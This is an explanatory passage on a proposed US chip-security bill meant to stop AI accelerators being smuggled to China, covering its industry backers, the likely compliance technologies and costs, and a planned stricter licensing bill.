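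The security companies GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, support the bill. They wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 that better verification could speed up export approvals and open new markets to chipmakers. They acknowledged that they would also benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. Faster approvals and new markets would give chipmakers a commercial reason to adopt the technology, but the chipmakers' association opposed the bill because it feared losing exports.

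### What the law would make companies buy

The effect on demand depends mostly on what the Commerce Department accepts.

| Requirement | What companies would probably pay for |
|---|---|
| Audits are enough | Inspectors and record-keeping |
| Pings from existing chips | Firmware updates and a network of servers |
| Pings with a tamper-resistant key | A small shielded circuit in each new chip |
| A licence to keep the chip running | Protection for the key and for the circuits that enforce the licence |

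The March text guarantees only the first row. Exporters have little reason to go beyond it, because smuggling mainly harms the government's policy, not the seller. Nvidia has normally been paid by the time a reseller diverts a chip. A chipmaker that voluntarily met a stricter standard would pay for the extra work and might lose sales. Earlier rules for the Trusted Platform Module show that a mandate can create demand for a security chip that few buyers want, but only if the mandate names the chip.

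If the Department eventually required a tamper-resistant key, the protection could be fairly cheap. The key is small and the chip uses it only occasionally, much as a bank card does, so designers would not have to shield or encrypt the accelerator's whole memory. But they would have to build the circuit that guards the key into the accelerator, because a smuggler could unsolder a separate security chip and leave it answering pings in Malaysia while the accelerator went to China. A circuit that guards only this key would do little to stop someone from stealing model weights from the accelerator's memory.

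The requirement would apply only to chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. Nvidia might still put the circuit in every accelerator, because maintaining two designs could cost more than the extra parts. American buyers would then get the circuit without asking for it.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. Under the Chip Security Act, a smuggler who disconnects a chip can still sell it as a working accelerator. If hardware enforced Foster's licence, the smuggler would have to break that protection before the chip was of any use. Chinese buyers would then have a reason to pay for attacks on the protection, and the US government would have a reason to specify how much tampering the chip must withstand.
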